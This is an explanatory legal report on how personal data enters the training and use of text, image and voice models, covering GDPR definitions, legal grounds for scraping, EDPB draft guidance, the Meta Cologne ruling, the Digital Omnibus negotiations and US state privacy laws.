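# Personal data in deep learning systems that process text, images and voice: legal duties and how far they can be met

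## How personal data enters deep learning systems and what the law asks

In deep learning, engineers train a neural network, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, on example texts, pictures and recordings. They adjust the numbers until the network can continue a sentence, recognise a face or transcribe speech. Developers of large systems take many of these examples from the web, and much of what is on the web is about people. Once a system is in service, its users add more personal data when they paste in letters, upload photographs and talk to it.

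Since 2018, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has set the rules for handling personal data in Europe. It applies to neural networks, though it has no chapter on them, because lawmakers wrote it to cover any technique and because "processing", the activity it regulates, includes almost anything done with data, from collecting it to erasing it. Copying a web page that describes someone, training on that page, and answering a user's question about the person are all processing.

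### From a website to a user's query

A freelance photographer might post a portrait of a baker on her personal website, with his name and town in the caption. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how such a picture reaches an image generator. It examines DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that another group of researchers released in 2023 for training image models.

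The photographer is responsible at first, because she chose to publish the portrait. The baker may not know that she did. The portrait next enters the web archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation whose software visits pages in bulk and saves copies. CommonPool draws on the archive's snapshots from 2014 to 2022, so the portrait could have been there for years before image generators became popular.

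The dataset's curators then extracted the address of each image and the text attached to it from the archive, downloaded the images, discarded those that their filters flagged as toxic or pornographic, marked the position of faces and removed duplicates. They published a table that holds the baker's name and a link to his portrait, but not the portrait itself. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, distributes the table.

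CommonPool contains captions and links to images, so each developer who wants the images runs a script that scrapes them from the web again. The script blurs faces unless the developer turns blurring off. If an image has been deleted from its original address, the download fails, but the caption and any name in it stay in the dataset, and people who downloaded the image earlier keep their copies. When Hong and colleagues audited a sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked.

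The developer trains a model on the downloaded data and is responsible for that step. It is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool, since companies seldom disclose their training data. Its predecessor, LAION-5B, which a different group built in much the same way, was used to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. Its curators had advised against using it in deployed products without careful investigation. Once the generator is finished, a user may type the baker's name into it, or upload a snapshot of him and ask for changes. The company that operates the service is responsible for what it does with the request, and a business that uses the service for its own purposes may also be responsible.

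### Training and inference

Training turns the collection into a model. The network begins with random numbers. A program gives it an example with something missing, such as a sentence without its next word, or the baker's portrait obscured by visual noise, along with its caption. The network produces a guess, and the program measures how far it is from the original and shifts the numbers very slightly in the direction that would have improved it. The program repeats this with further examples, billions of times. The portrait leaves a tiny change to numbers that all the other pictures have changed too, rather than a saved file. However, a model can retain some examples closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

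Inference is the use of the finished model. The network takes a user's words, picture or voice and computes text, an image or sound in response. This doesn't change the numbers in the model, but the operator may log the request and later train on the log. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so a reply about the baker may use a page that someone posted that morning.

### Personal data and PII

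Under Article 4 of the GDPR, information of any kind is personal data if it relates to a natural person whom somebody has identified or could identify. The law calls this person the data subject. A natural person is a human being rather than a company, and the regulation does not cover the dead. Public information can be personal data, since, as Hong and colleagues point out, the GDPR has no exemption for public material. The baker's portrait is therefore personal data even though it has been on open view for years. Information about an identifiable person also counts when it would not identify them by itself. If the caption adds that the baker was in a bad mood that day, his mood is personal data too.

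American law and most engineering documentation use the term personally identifiable information, or PII. NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions in its glossary entry *PII*. The most widely used covers information that can distinguish or trace an individual's identity, alone or together with other information linked or linkable to that individual. As written, this definition is broad. Federal guidance in *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* does not tie the term to any fixed category and requires agencies to assess the risk case by case. NIST's glossary entry *personal data* even lists that term as a synonym for PII.

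Removing PII from a dataset may not remove all the personal data in it. Software that strips PII mostly searches for a list of items, such as names, addresses, telephone numbers, card numbers and perhaps faces. An engineer who reports that a dataset is free of PII usually means that a tool found nothing more on its list. Under the European test, the remaining material is still personal data if it relates to a person somebody could identify.

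The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, splits that test into two questions in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The first is whether the information relates to a person by its content, purpose or effect. The second is whether someone can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. On this reading, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they could be treated differently, which does not require a name. The draft gives the example of a street seen on live CCTV, where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs but only one does both, so "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies that individual. The result of the test can differ from one holder of the data to another.

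An unsigned forum post might read, "I'm the only dentist on the island and I started dialysis in March." A PII filter may well let this through because it contains no name, number or address, but it is personal data about health for anyone who can find out who the island's dentist is. A post complaining that the bus was late is not personal data unless a username or a link back to the page identifies its writer. Developers cannot sort millions of posts by hand, and the EDPB does not let them assume that the posts contain no personal data. A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), gives the example of old forum and social media pages without direct identifiers. The developer does not have to contact each writer, because that would take disproportionate effort, but must still publish a notice and apply safeguards. The same draft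 warns that a model connected to web search could identify people who meant to write anonymously.

Suppose that the download script has blurred the baker's face, and that he is standing in his own shop. The blur removes his face, the item on the list, but leaves the tiled oven, the shop sign in the window and the caption, and the dataset's table still links to the sharp original. The EDPB would consider neighbours and colleagues among the people who might identify him, and any regular customer would know him. The blur might have been enough if he had been standing against a plain white wall, with no caption and no link.

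A voice recording can contain personal data even when its transcript does not. If a woman reads out a weather forecast, the transcript contains nothing about her, and a tool that scans transcripts would find nothing to remove. But the recording conveys her accent, perhaps her approximate age, and a voice her friends would know at once. The EDPB gives "the one with the northern accent" as an example of identification by attribute, and its draft on scraping treats publicly available voice recordings as personal data without discussing what the speakers say.

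Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. This category covers data that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. A photograph counts as biometric data only when a specific technical process, such as face recognition, makes it a means of identifying or authenticating the person shown. Likewise, a voice recording becomes biometric data if a company turns it into a voiceprint. Whether a file is special category data can therefore depend on how a company processes it.

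### Who answers for the data

The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. A private person who keeps the baker's portrait in a family album is neither, because the regulation exempts purely personal or household activity. The photographer, who uses the portrait to attract customers, is a controller.

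Whether an organisation is a controller or a processor depends on who makes the decisions. If a model developer hires a scraping firm and tells it which sources and kinds of data to collect, the EDPB would generally regard the developer as controller and the firm as processor. If the developer reuses a dataset that another organisation has already scraped, each is in principle the controller of its own processing, and the scraper is not responsible for the reuse. Two organisations that set the collection criteria together for a shared model are joint controllers. If the controller can identify the people in the data, the EDPB treats the data as personal for the processor too, even if the processor does not know their names.

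Hong and colleagues recount the case of a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". The curators were indeed not hosting the images, but the reply is weak as an account of European law, because making data available is itself processing, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a party can be a joint controller without having access to the data.

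The regulation covers controllers and processors established in the Union, wherever they process the data. It also covers those established elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. An American company that sells a chatbot to Europeans is therefore covered. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a foreign nonprofit that only archives web pages.

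### The principles

Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow, whatever the technology. Training on web-scale data strains each of them.

| Principle | What the controller must do | Why web-scale training strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Have a legal ground, act fairly and tell people about the processing | Scrapers have no contact with most of the people whose data they copy |
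| Purpose limitation | Collect for a specified purpose and avoid incompatible reuse | People posted the material for other reasons, and a general-purpose model may have no settled use yet |
| Data minimisation | Process only what the purpose requires | Developers gather billions of items and can rarely say which ones they needed |
| Accuracy | Keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date | Stale and false pages go in with the rest, and models can produce errors about real people |
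| Storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form no longer than necessary | Copies persist in archives and downloads, and developers cannot easily delete data from a trained model |
| Integrity and confidentiality (security) | Protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage | Public datasets circulate freely, and a model may reveal training data to strangers |
| Accountability | Be able to demonstrate compliance with all of the above | Developers often do not know whose data they hold |

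The EDPB calls compliance "challenging" and finds it "not obvious" how a developer can meet the accountability principle with scraped data, but insists that the developer must. Hong and colleagues, drawing on the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argue that indiscriminate scraping violates minimisation and purpose limitation outright. The EDPB reads minimisation more leniently and permits training on very large volumes of data, provided that the controller works out before scraping which personal data the model does not need and keeps it out. A crawler with no collection criteria would fail under either reading. The two positions differ in how much they expect of filtering, and that depends on how well the filters work.

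### What binds and what only guides

The sources cited so far carry different weight. The GDPR is a statute and, in its closing words, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Its articles create the duties. The numbered recitals before them explain what the lawmakers meant, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot impose a duty by itself.

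Judgments of the Court of Justice settle what the statute means, and national courts and authorities must follow them. *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, concerned when data counts as personal for the party that receives it. The EDPB took the judgment into account in its anonymisation draft, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

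EDPB guidelines and opinions rank lower. They bind neither courts nor companies, though the Board can also issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree over a case. They carry weight in practice because the Board consists of the heads of the national authorities and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor, according to the National Law Review. A company may reject a guideline and win in court, but it will first have to deal with a regulator whose head sits on the body that adopted it. Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which the Board issued in December 2024, has this status.

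Drafts rank even lower. On 7 July, the Board adopted drafts of both its 2026 texts, on anonymisation and on scraping, for public consultation. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data web scraping and blockchain*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The drafts show how the authorities currently read the law, but the final wording may differ.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and related laws. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament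 and the Commission come next. Until they produce a law, developers have to work with the current definition in Article 4 of the GDPR.

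## Choosing a legal ground for training in the European Union

A developer needs a legal ground before it collects personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. A private company that scrapes the web has no contract with the people whose data it collects, no law obliges it to train a model, and the training isn't needed to protect anyone's life. Public tasks belong mainly to public bodies. In practice, that leaves consent and legitimate interest, and the EDPB notes in its draft on scraping that private developers of generative AI often choose legitimate interest.

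The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) reminds national authorities that the law does not rank the legal grounds. A developer may therefore rely on legitimate interest without first showing that consent is impossible, but it must show that the ground it chose fits what it is doing.

### Consent

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The controller must also be able to prove that they consented.

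The baker has not given such consent to a company that scrapes his portrait. Consent must be free, which requires a real chance to refuse, but the company never asks him. It must be for a specific purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not yet know what the model will do. It must be informed, so he would have to know at least who wants the portrait and why. The EDPB observes that some people do not even know that their data is online. Consent must also be unambiguous, which requires an act of his own, so neither his silence nor the photographer's decision to publish is enough. Even if he had posted the portrait himself, he would have agreed only to show it to visitors.

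If a person withdraws consent, training that took place before the withdrawal stays lawful. But the developer must find that person's portrait among billions of others and stop using it, and it cannot easily remove the portrait's influence from a model it has already trained.

The EDPB concludes that consent will "most probably" not be available for scraping. It reasons that the developer collects the data indirectly and on a large scale, has no relationship with the people concerned, and most likely cannot identify them all or ask for their consent beforehand.

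Many websites have a file called robots.txt, in which the site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. According to the EDPB, a developer cannot treat a missing robots.txt file, or one that does not apply to its crawler, as consent. The site's owner is often not the data subject, and the file may be missing only because nobody thought about crawlers.

Consent remains workable when the developer deals directly with a manageable number of people. A company that builds speech software can recruit forty speakers, tell them who will use their recordings and what systems they will train, and record only those who agree. If it files the recordings under speaker codes, it can remove those of a speaker who withdraws consent before the next training run. When the product is meant to reproduce a paid actor's voice, the contract may be a more secure legal ground, since an actor who had only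 given consent could withdraw it after launch.

A licence from the photographer settles the copyright in a photograph, but the photographer cannot consent for the person in it. The developer also needs a release from that person, and a release signed in 2015 for an advertising campaign is hardly specific to AI training. Chatbot operators can ask their users for permission to train on conversations, as long as users can refuse without being disadvantaged. But a user's permission does not cover other people whose data appears in the conversation, such as a brother whose letter she pastes in.

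### The three conditions of legitimate interest

Legitimate interest suits scraping because it does not require anyone's consent. Instead, the controller must meet three conditions, and it cannot rely on this ground if it fails any of them.

To rely on legitimate interests, a developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Few developers will fail this requirement. The EDPB accepts, for example, the development of a conversational agent to assist users or of a system that detects fraud. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to law. Where a developer has not yet decided what a general-purpose model is for, the EDPB recommends stating whether the objective of the development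 is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

Necessity is harder to satisfy. The processing must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way that would work equally well. In the tennis case, the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A developer that scrapes the web usually cannot do this, but it can often collect less data. The EDPB says that narrowing the collection criteria may be crucial here, and it mentions pseudonymised and synthetic data as less intrusive alternatives. A developer could partly test whether a model needs a particular source by training small models with and without it, although the result might not hold for a large model.

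Most disputes depend on the balancing test, which weighs the controller's interest against the interests and fundamental rights of the people in the data. Article 6 singles out children for particular protection. The interests and risks the EDPB considers for data subjects are their wish to keep control of their data, the danger that they will censor themselves if they feel watched, and the harm from deepfakes. These weigh more heavily when the data include locations, financial details or anything about minors, and when the collection is large or indiscriminate. The EDPB also counts against the developer how hard it is for people to keep their data from being scraped or to get it out of a model afterwards.

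#### Reasonable expectations

Part of the balancing test is whether people could reasonably have expected this use of their data. The EDPB accepts that many people now know others may reuse what they post, but not that they must expect it everywhere, for every purpose and from every company. Reuse is easier to expect for an article on an open blog than for a post on a social network with restricted access. It also matters whether the writer is a public figure or a child. Publishing a privacy notice does not by itself create the expectation, though the notice may count as one factor.

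Two of the EDPB's examples show that users' reasonable expectations depend heavily on how the website treats scraping. If a freely accessible platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, they can reasonably expect third parties to train AI on their uploads. They cannot reasonably expect this if the platform states that it does not allow AI training and blocks crawlers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out software. A robots.txt file that forbids crawling therefore weighs against the developer. If there is no such file, the developer still lacks the users' consent, and the absence helps it at most somewhat when its interests are balanced against theirs.

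#### Mitigating measures

A developer that would lose the balancing test may still win it by reducing the impact on the data subjects. The EDPB's list of possible measures includes:

- leaving out intrusive sites, pages behind a login, and material that could expose someone to abuse or violence;
- replacing names and other direct identifiers with placeholders during training;
- publishing an up-to-date list of the scraped websites;
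- letting people object before collection begins, for instance through an opt-out list, without having to give reasons;
- removing duplicates and taking other steps against memorisation.

Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigating measures. This rule is sensible but difficult to apply, because the EDPB's own lists overlap. The EDPB recommends excluding certain sources and pseudonymising data to meet the minimisation principle, and then lists both again as mitigating measures. A developer would have to explain which of its exclusions go beyond the legal minimum, and the draft gives little guidance on this. An opt-out that works before collection is easier to defend as going beyond that minimum.

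### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a text model to draft replies for customer service staff. It plans to use 200 million public posts from French-language forums and social networks, so that the model learns how people describe a problem when they are annoyed and typing on a phone.

The interest gives it no difficulty. The product is lawful, the company can describe it in a sentence, and it is building it now.

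To assess necessity, the company first tries training on product manuals and synthetic dialogues. If the resulting model handles slang and spelling mistakes poorly, the company has evidence that it needs real posts, and it should keep that evidence. Because it does not need to know who wrote the posts, it discards usernames, profile pages and location tags before storing anything, and collects posts only from boards about consumer products, housing and travel.

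The company then applies the balancing test to the posts. Those on an open board that tells its members about scraping are the easiest to justify using. The company leaves out networks that require a login and forums that forbid crawlers. It also leaves out an addiction support group, although anyone can read it, and a homework site with many teenage users. Posts from 2009 are harder to justify using because their writers could not have expected generative AI, so the company sets a cut-off date.

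In one of the remaining posts, a tenant names her landlord and accuses him of keeping her deposit. Only she chose to publish this. The company can replace his name with a placeholder, remove duplicates of the post, filter names from the model's output, and open an objection form two months before training. With these measures, the assessment probably succeeds. The landlord's case is still its weakest point, because he is unlikely to hear of the form and his neighbours may recognise the dispute without his name. If the company had taken everything it could reach, including the support group and the pages behind logins, the assessment would probably have failed, and a notice on the company's website would not have changed that.

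The EDPB reaches a similar conclusion in its own example of a text model. The developer uses only freely accessible sources whose content the data subjects have manifestly made public themselves, and excludes copyright works whose owners have objected to text and data mining. It limits memorisation and problematic output, helps people exercise their rights where it can re-identify them, and names its sources in a public privacy policy. The EDPB says the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" in such a case.

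Few real datasets contain only what people wrote about themselves. A general web crawl also collects much that one person wrote about another, such as a tenant's complaint or the caption under a baker's portrait. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives no example of a developer that applies every safeguard but trains on such material, which leaves the most common case undecided.

The EDPB gives the contrasting example of a company that collects many publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator. The company takes no additional measures to protect the training data or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse, and the EDPB says that it cannot rely on legitimate interest, even though the recordings are public. Cloned voices are easily used for impersonation, and the EDPB lists generated speech among the deepfakes that threaten people's dignity. The example does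 not rule out legitimate interest for all voice generators, since the problem is this company's lack of safeguards. Consent from recruited speakers would be safer for such a product, and far more realistic than for a text model.

### Meta's training before the Cologne court

A German court had already applied the three conditions to a very large collection of public posts. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, starting on 27 May. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction, but the court refused on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25).

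The court, which could make only a summary examination in interim proceedings, found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI, that no less intrusive means would have served it equally well, and that its interest outweighed those of the users. It gave weight to Meta's plan to use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find. Meta had also notified its users, who could object or set their posts to private before training started, and had committed to removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data across their services, because Meta was not linking the data of individual users. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, had also decided not to stop the training.

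The consumer association said afterwards that it still seriously doubted that the plan was legal. Two steps in the court's reasoning are open to criticism. First, the court treated sensitive data that ends up in the training set by analogy with a Court of Justice ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*. But a search engine links to someone else's page and can remove the link when a person complains, whereas Meta was copying posts into a training set and building a product from them. Under the EDPB's July 2026 draft, the ruling can be relevant to scraping, but only for comparable activities and under strict conditions.

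The other difficulty is that many people may not have expected their posts to be used for training. Some of the posts were more than a decade old, and a person who shared holiday pictures in 2012 had no reason to think of language models. The chance to object reduces this problem for people who still use their accounts and read Meta's notices, but it does little for those who have forgotten an old account or who appear in a friend's posts.

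The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, on 12 August 2025 for lack of urgency. Neither this interim ruling nor the Cologne one binds a court that hears the question in full, and neither court referred the question to the Court of Justice. The Cologne decision suggests to developers which safeguards judges notice, but Meta, unlike scrapers, had a direct channel to most of the people whose posts it used.

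### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus would make three changes to the GDPR that bear on training. A new Article 88c would state that controllers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remains in AI systems even though the developer tried to keep it out. The definition of personal data would also become narrower. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, information would no longer be personal data for a controller that lacks reasonable means to identify the person.

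In a joint opinion adopted on 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. They supported Article 88c provided that safeguards accompanied it, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, adds a call for clarity about the scope of the exception for leftover sensitive data.

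#### How the governments changed their minds

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, deleted the proposal's new definition in their first compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. In a second text, dated 15 April 2026, they explicitly opposed Article 88c, a harder line than the data protection authorities had taken. In late June, a group of states led by Germany had the package removed from the Council's agenda to gain time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech industry association AAVIT.

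The clause returned in September, numbered 88bis, in a draft leaked from the Irish government, which was chairing the Council. The European teachers' unions objected at once, in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), that companies would be able to train AI on students' and educators' data. The governments nevertheless kept the clause in their October negotiating position, document ST 14756/2026. The German trade publication KIberblick sets out the main provisions in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

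| Matter | Law in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Available case by case under Article 6; no article on AI | Article 88c names it as a ground for developing and operating AI, with an unconditional right to object | Article 88bis names it; the balancing test stays; safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply on every legal ground |
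| Sensitive data left over in training data | Prohibited unless an existing exception applies | New exception; the developer removes what it finds unless that takes disproportionate effort | Exception for incidental remnants only; the developer deletes what it finds or, where that is technically impossible, keeps it out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Definition of personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Not personal for a holder without reasonable means to identify the person | Wording unchanged; under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person |

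Article 25a brings back part of what the Commission wanted. A developer that bought pseudonymised call-centre transcripts and had no means of identifying the callers could treat the transcripts as non-personal data. If it passed them to someone who could identify the callers, it would again be processing personal data. Processors would remain subject to the GDPR in every case. This approach is close to what the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB*, and it would change little for scraped web text, which is full of names.

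#### The arguments

The fiercest critic is noyb, the privacy organisation that the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the Council's text makes processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful and lets companies use data that people entered decades ago, even if those people were never their customers. The organisation calls this "digital expropriation". It argues that the change favours the large American platforms, because most European firms have neither comparable data nor the capital to compete. It also objects that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without a fundamental rights assessment.

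The word "automatically" is too strong if KIberblick's account of the text is right. Article 88bis refers back to the legitimate interest ground in Article 6, so the balancing test still applies, and a company that fails it would still have no legal ground. Rudl (2026) also reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Article 6 remains the basis.

noyb has the stronger argument on safeguards. It points out that the rights and duties mentioned in Article 88bis would apply even without the reference, which is correct for processing under legitimate interest. Article 21 already lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation, though the controller may continue if it shows compelling reasons. The Commission's draft would have gone further by giving people an unconditional right to object. The Council's version adds something only where a company relies on another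 ground, such as a contract, to which Article 21 does not apply today.

Supporters mainly want certainty. Companies already train on the basis of legitimate interest, but they cannot be sure that this ground is valid until a court has ruled. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026), a statement by the European technology industry association, welcomes the package as a response to fragmented data rules and uncertainty about pseudonymisation, but finds the proposal too timid. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister for foreign affairs and trade, defended the Council's position as a simplification that maintains high privacy standards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

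Arguably, both camps exaggerate. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that Article 88c "clarifies, but it does not transform". People generally do not expect companies to train models on their data, and this would still weigh against the developer. The right to object would still be largely theoretical once the model exists. On this view, a developer that fails the EDPB's test today would also fail it under the new article. This reading of the law seems right, although a regulator may be slower to act against a practice that the statute names as permissible.

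Marina Kaljurand, one of the members of the European Parliament in charge of the file, has objected to special treatment for AI in the rules on sensitive data. According to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, she said that lighter safeguards would imply that AI handles such data more safely than other software does, and would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

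#### The position in December 2026

Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. According to Rudl and KIberblick, Germany's objections concern the lack of an impact assessment, the protection of trade secrets and the rules on cookies more than AI training.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on data subjects' rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the negotiations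 cannot begin until it does.

Opposition continued in November. A broad coalition of organisations appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH). In Ireland, 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent, according to Kitson's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (2026). The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the respondents' employers might be expected to welcome lighter rules.

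A developer that starts collecting data now cannot rely on Article 88bis. It needs a written assessment under the existing Article 6, and will need much the same document if the Council's version becomes law.

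## Training on personal data under laws outside the European Union

Suppose the baker's portrait appears on the photographer's open website with his full name in the caption, and he agreed to this. A large commercial developer copies it to train an image generator. In the EU the portrait is personal data, and the developer has to pass the balancing test. In several other places the outcome depends on whether the portrait counts as public and who made it public.

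### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but federal statutes cover particular fields such as health, credit and children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has ordered some companies to delete models they built on improperly obtained data. Twenty-two states have general privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). A separate Illinois law requires written consent before a company takes a faceprint. If the baker lives in a state without a privacy law, the developer generally needs no legal ground to train on his portrait.

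House Republicans want to replace the state laws with a single national one. Representative John Joyce introduced their bill, the SECURE Data Act, on 22 April 2026, as Zweifel-Keegan and Botero report in *SECURE Data Act*. The bill would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and would require consent for sensitive data. Companies could collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. At a June hearing covered by Roll Call, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that businesses could keep collecting whatever they like if they mention it in a privacy policy. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a developer that discloses "training general-purpose models" as its purpose could justify collecting almost any amount of data. In *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), the think tank ITIF, which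 favours the bill, still expects "an uphill battle" for any federal privacy law.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers a for-profit company that does business in the state if its annual revenue exceeds a set amount, if it buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or if it earns half its revenue from selling or sharing data. The law does not cover a university that curates a dataset. The revenue threshold began at $25 million and has been $26.625 million since January 2025. The state privacy agency must adjust it regularly, according to IAPP's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Tracker*.

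Businesses covered by California's privacy law must tell people what personal data they collect and why, at or before the time they collect it. Californians can find out what data a business holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, stop its sale, and limit the use of sensitive information. A business does not need their consent to collect ordinary data, and they have no general right to refuse its use for training.

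These rights do not extend to "publicly available" information, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to narrow the exemption, defines as:

- information lawfully made available from government records;
- information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe was lawfully made public by the person concerned or comes from widely distributed media;
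- information made available by someone to whom the person disclosed it, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience.

The original 2018 act exempted only government records. Voters added the other exemptions in 2020 through Proposition 24, a ballot measure that otherwise mostly strengthened privacy rights.

The clause on unrestricted disclosure probably exempts the portrait, because the baker let the photographer take it, gave her his name and set no limit on who could see it. If so, the developer can train on it without telling him. The developer has to rely on this clause because the baker did not publish the portrait, and a freelance photographer's website is hardly widely distributed media. The clause would not apply if he had agreed only to a print for her studio wall. The exemption also excludes biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge,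 so it would not protect a developer that turned the portrait into a faceprint.

Hong and colleagues read the exemption more narrowly. They argue that a company scraping billions of items cannot have a reasonable basis for believing that people made each one public, because its software cannot distinguish deliberate publication from a leak or a post meant for a few friends. This is a good argument against treating an entire scraped dataset as exempt. It is weaker for a single open page with a professional portrait, and it does not rule out an exemption under the clause on unrestricted disclosure, which has no "reasonable basis" test.

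They also suggest that a Californian could still have a public photograph deleted. This appears to be wrong. According to a staff memo of the state privacy agency CalPrivacy (Mahoney, *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, 2026), consumer rights do not apply to exempt information at all. Even for other data, the deletion right has so far covered only what a business collected from the person, which excludes scraped material. A new law, SB 923, extends the right to information collected about the person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Sourcepoint, *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)*, 2026). But CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) describes the extension as covering "non-exempt"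 information, so it will probably not help the baker.

California requires data brokers to disclose whether they have sold consumer data to developers of generative AI or shared it with them, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians*. Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

### Oregon

Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act applies to anyone who handles the personal data of at least 100,000 Oregon consumers in a year, or at least 25,000 if more than a quarter of their revenue comes from selling personal data. Revenue alone does not bring an organization under the act. Since 1 July 2025 the act has also covered nonprofits, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Nonprofits*. Covering nonprofits matters for AI because they and research groups compile many of the datasets that companies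 train on.

Oregon also exempts public data, but has no clause on unrestricted disclosure. The exemption, as quoted in Public.Law's *ORS 646A.570*, covers government records, widely distributed media, and data that the controller had good reason to think a consumer had lawfully made public. The law defines a consumer as an Oregon resident acting in an individual or household context. The photographer posted the portrait to attract customers, so she was not acting as a consumer, and the baker did not post it himself. The exemption therefore probably does not apply, which would make the portrait personal data. If a friend had posted it, the developer could argue that the friend was "a consumer" and that the exemption applied.

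The definition may also exclude the baker if the portrait shows him at work and advertises his shop, because the act protects only people acting in an individual or household context.

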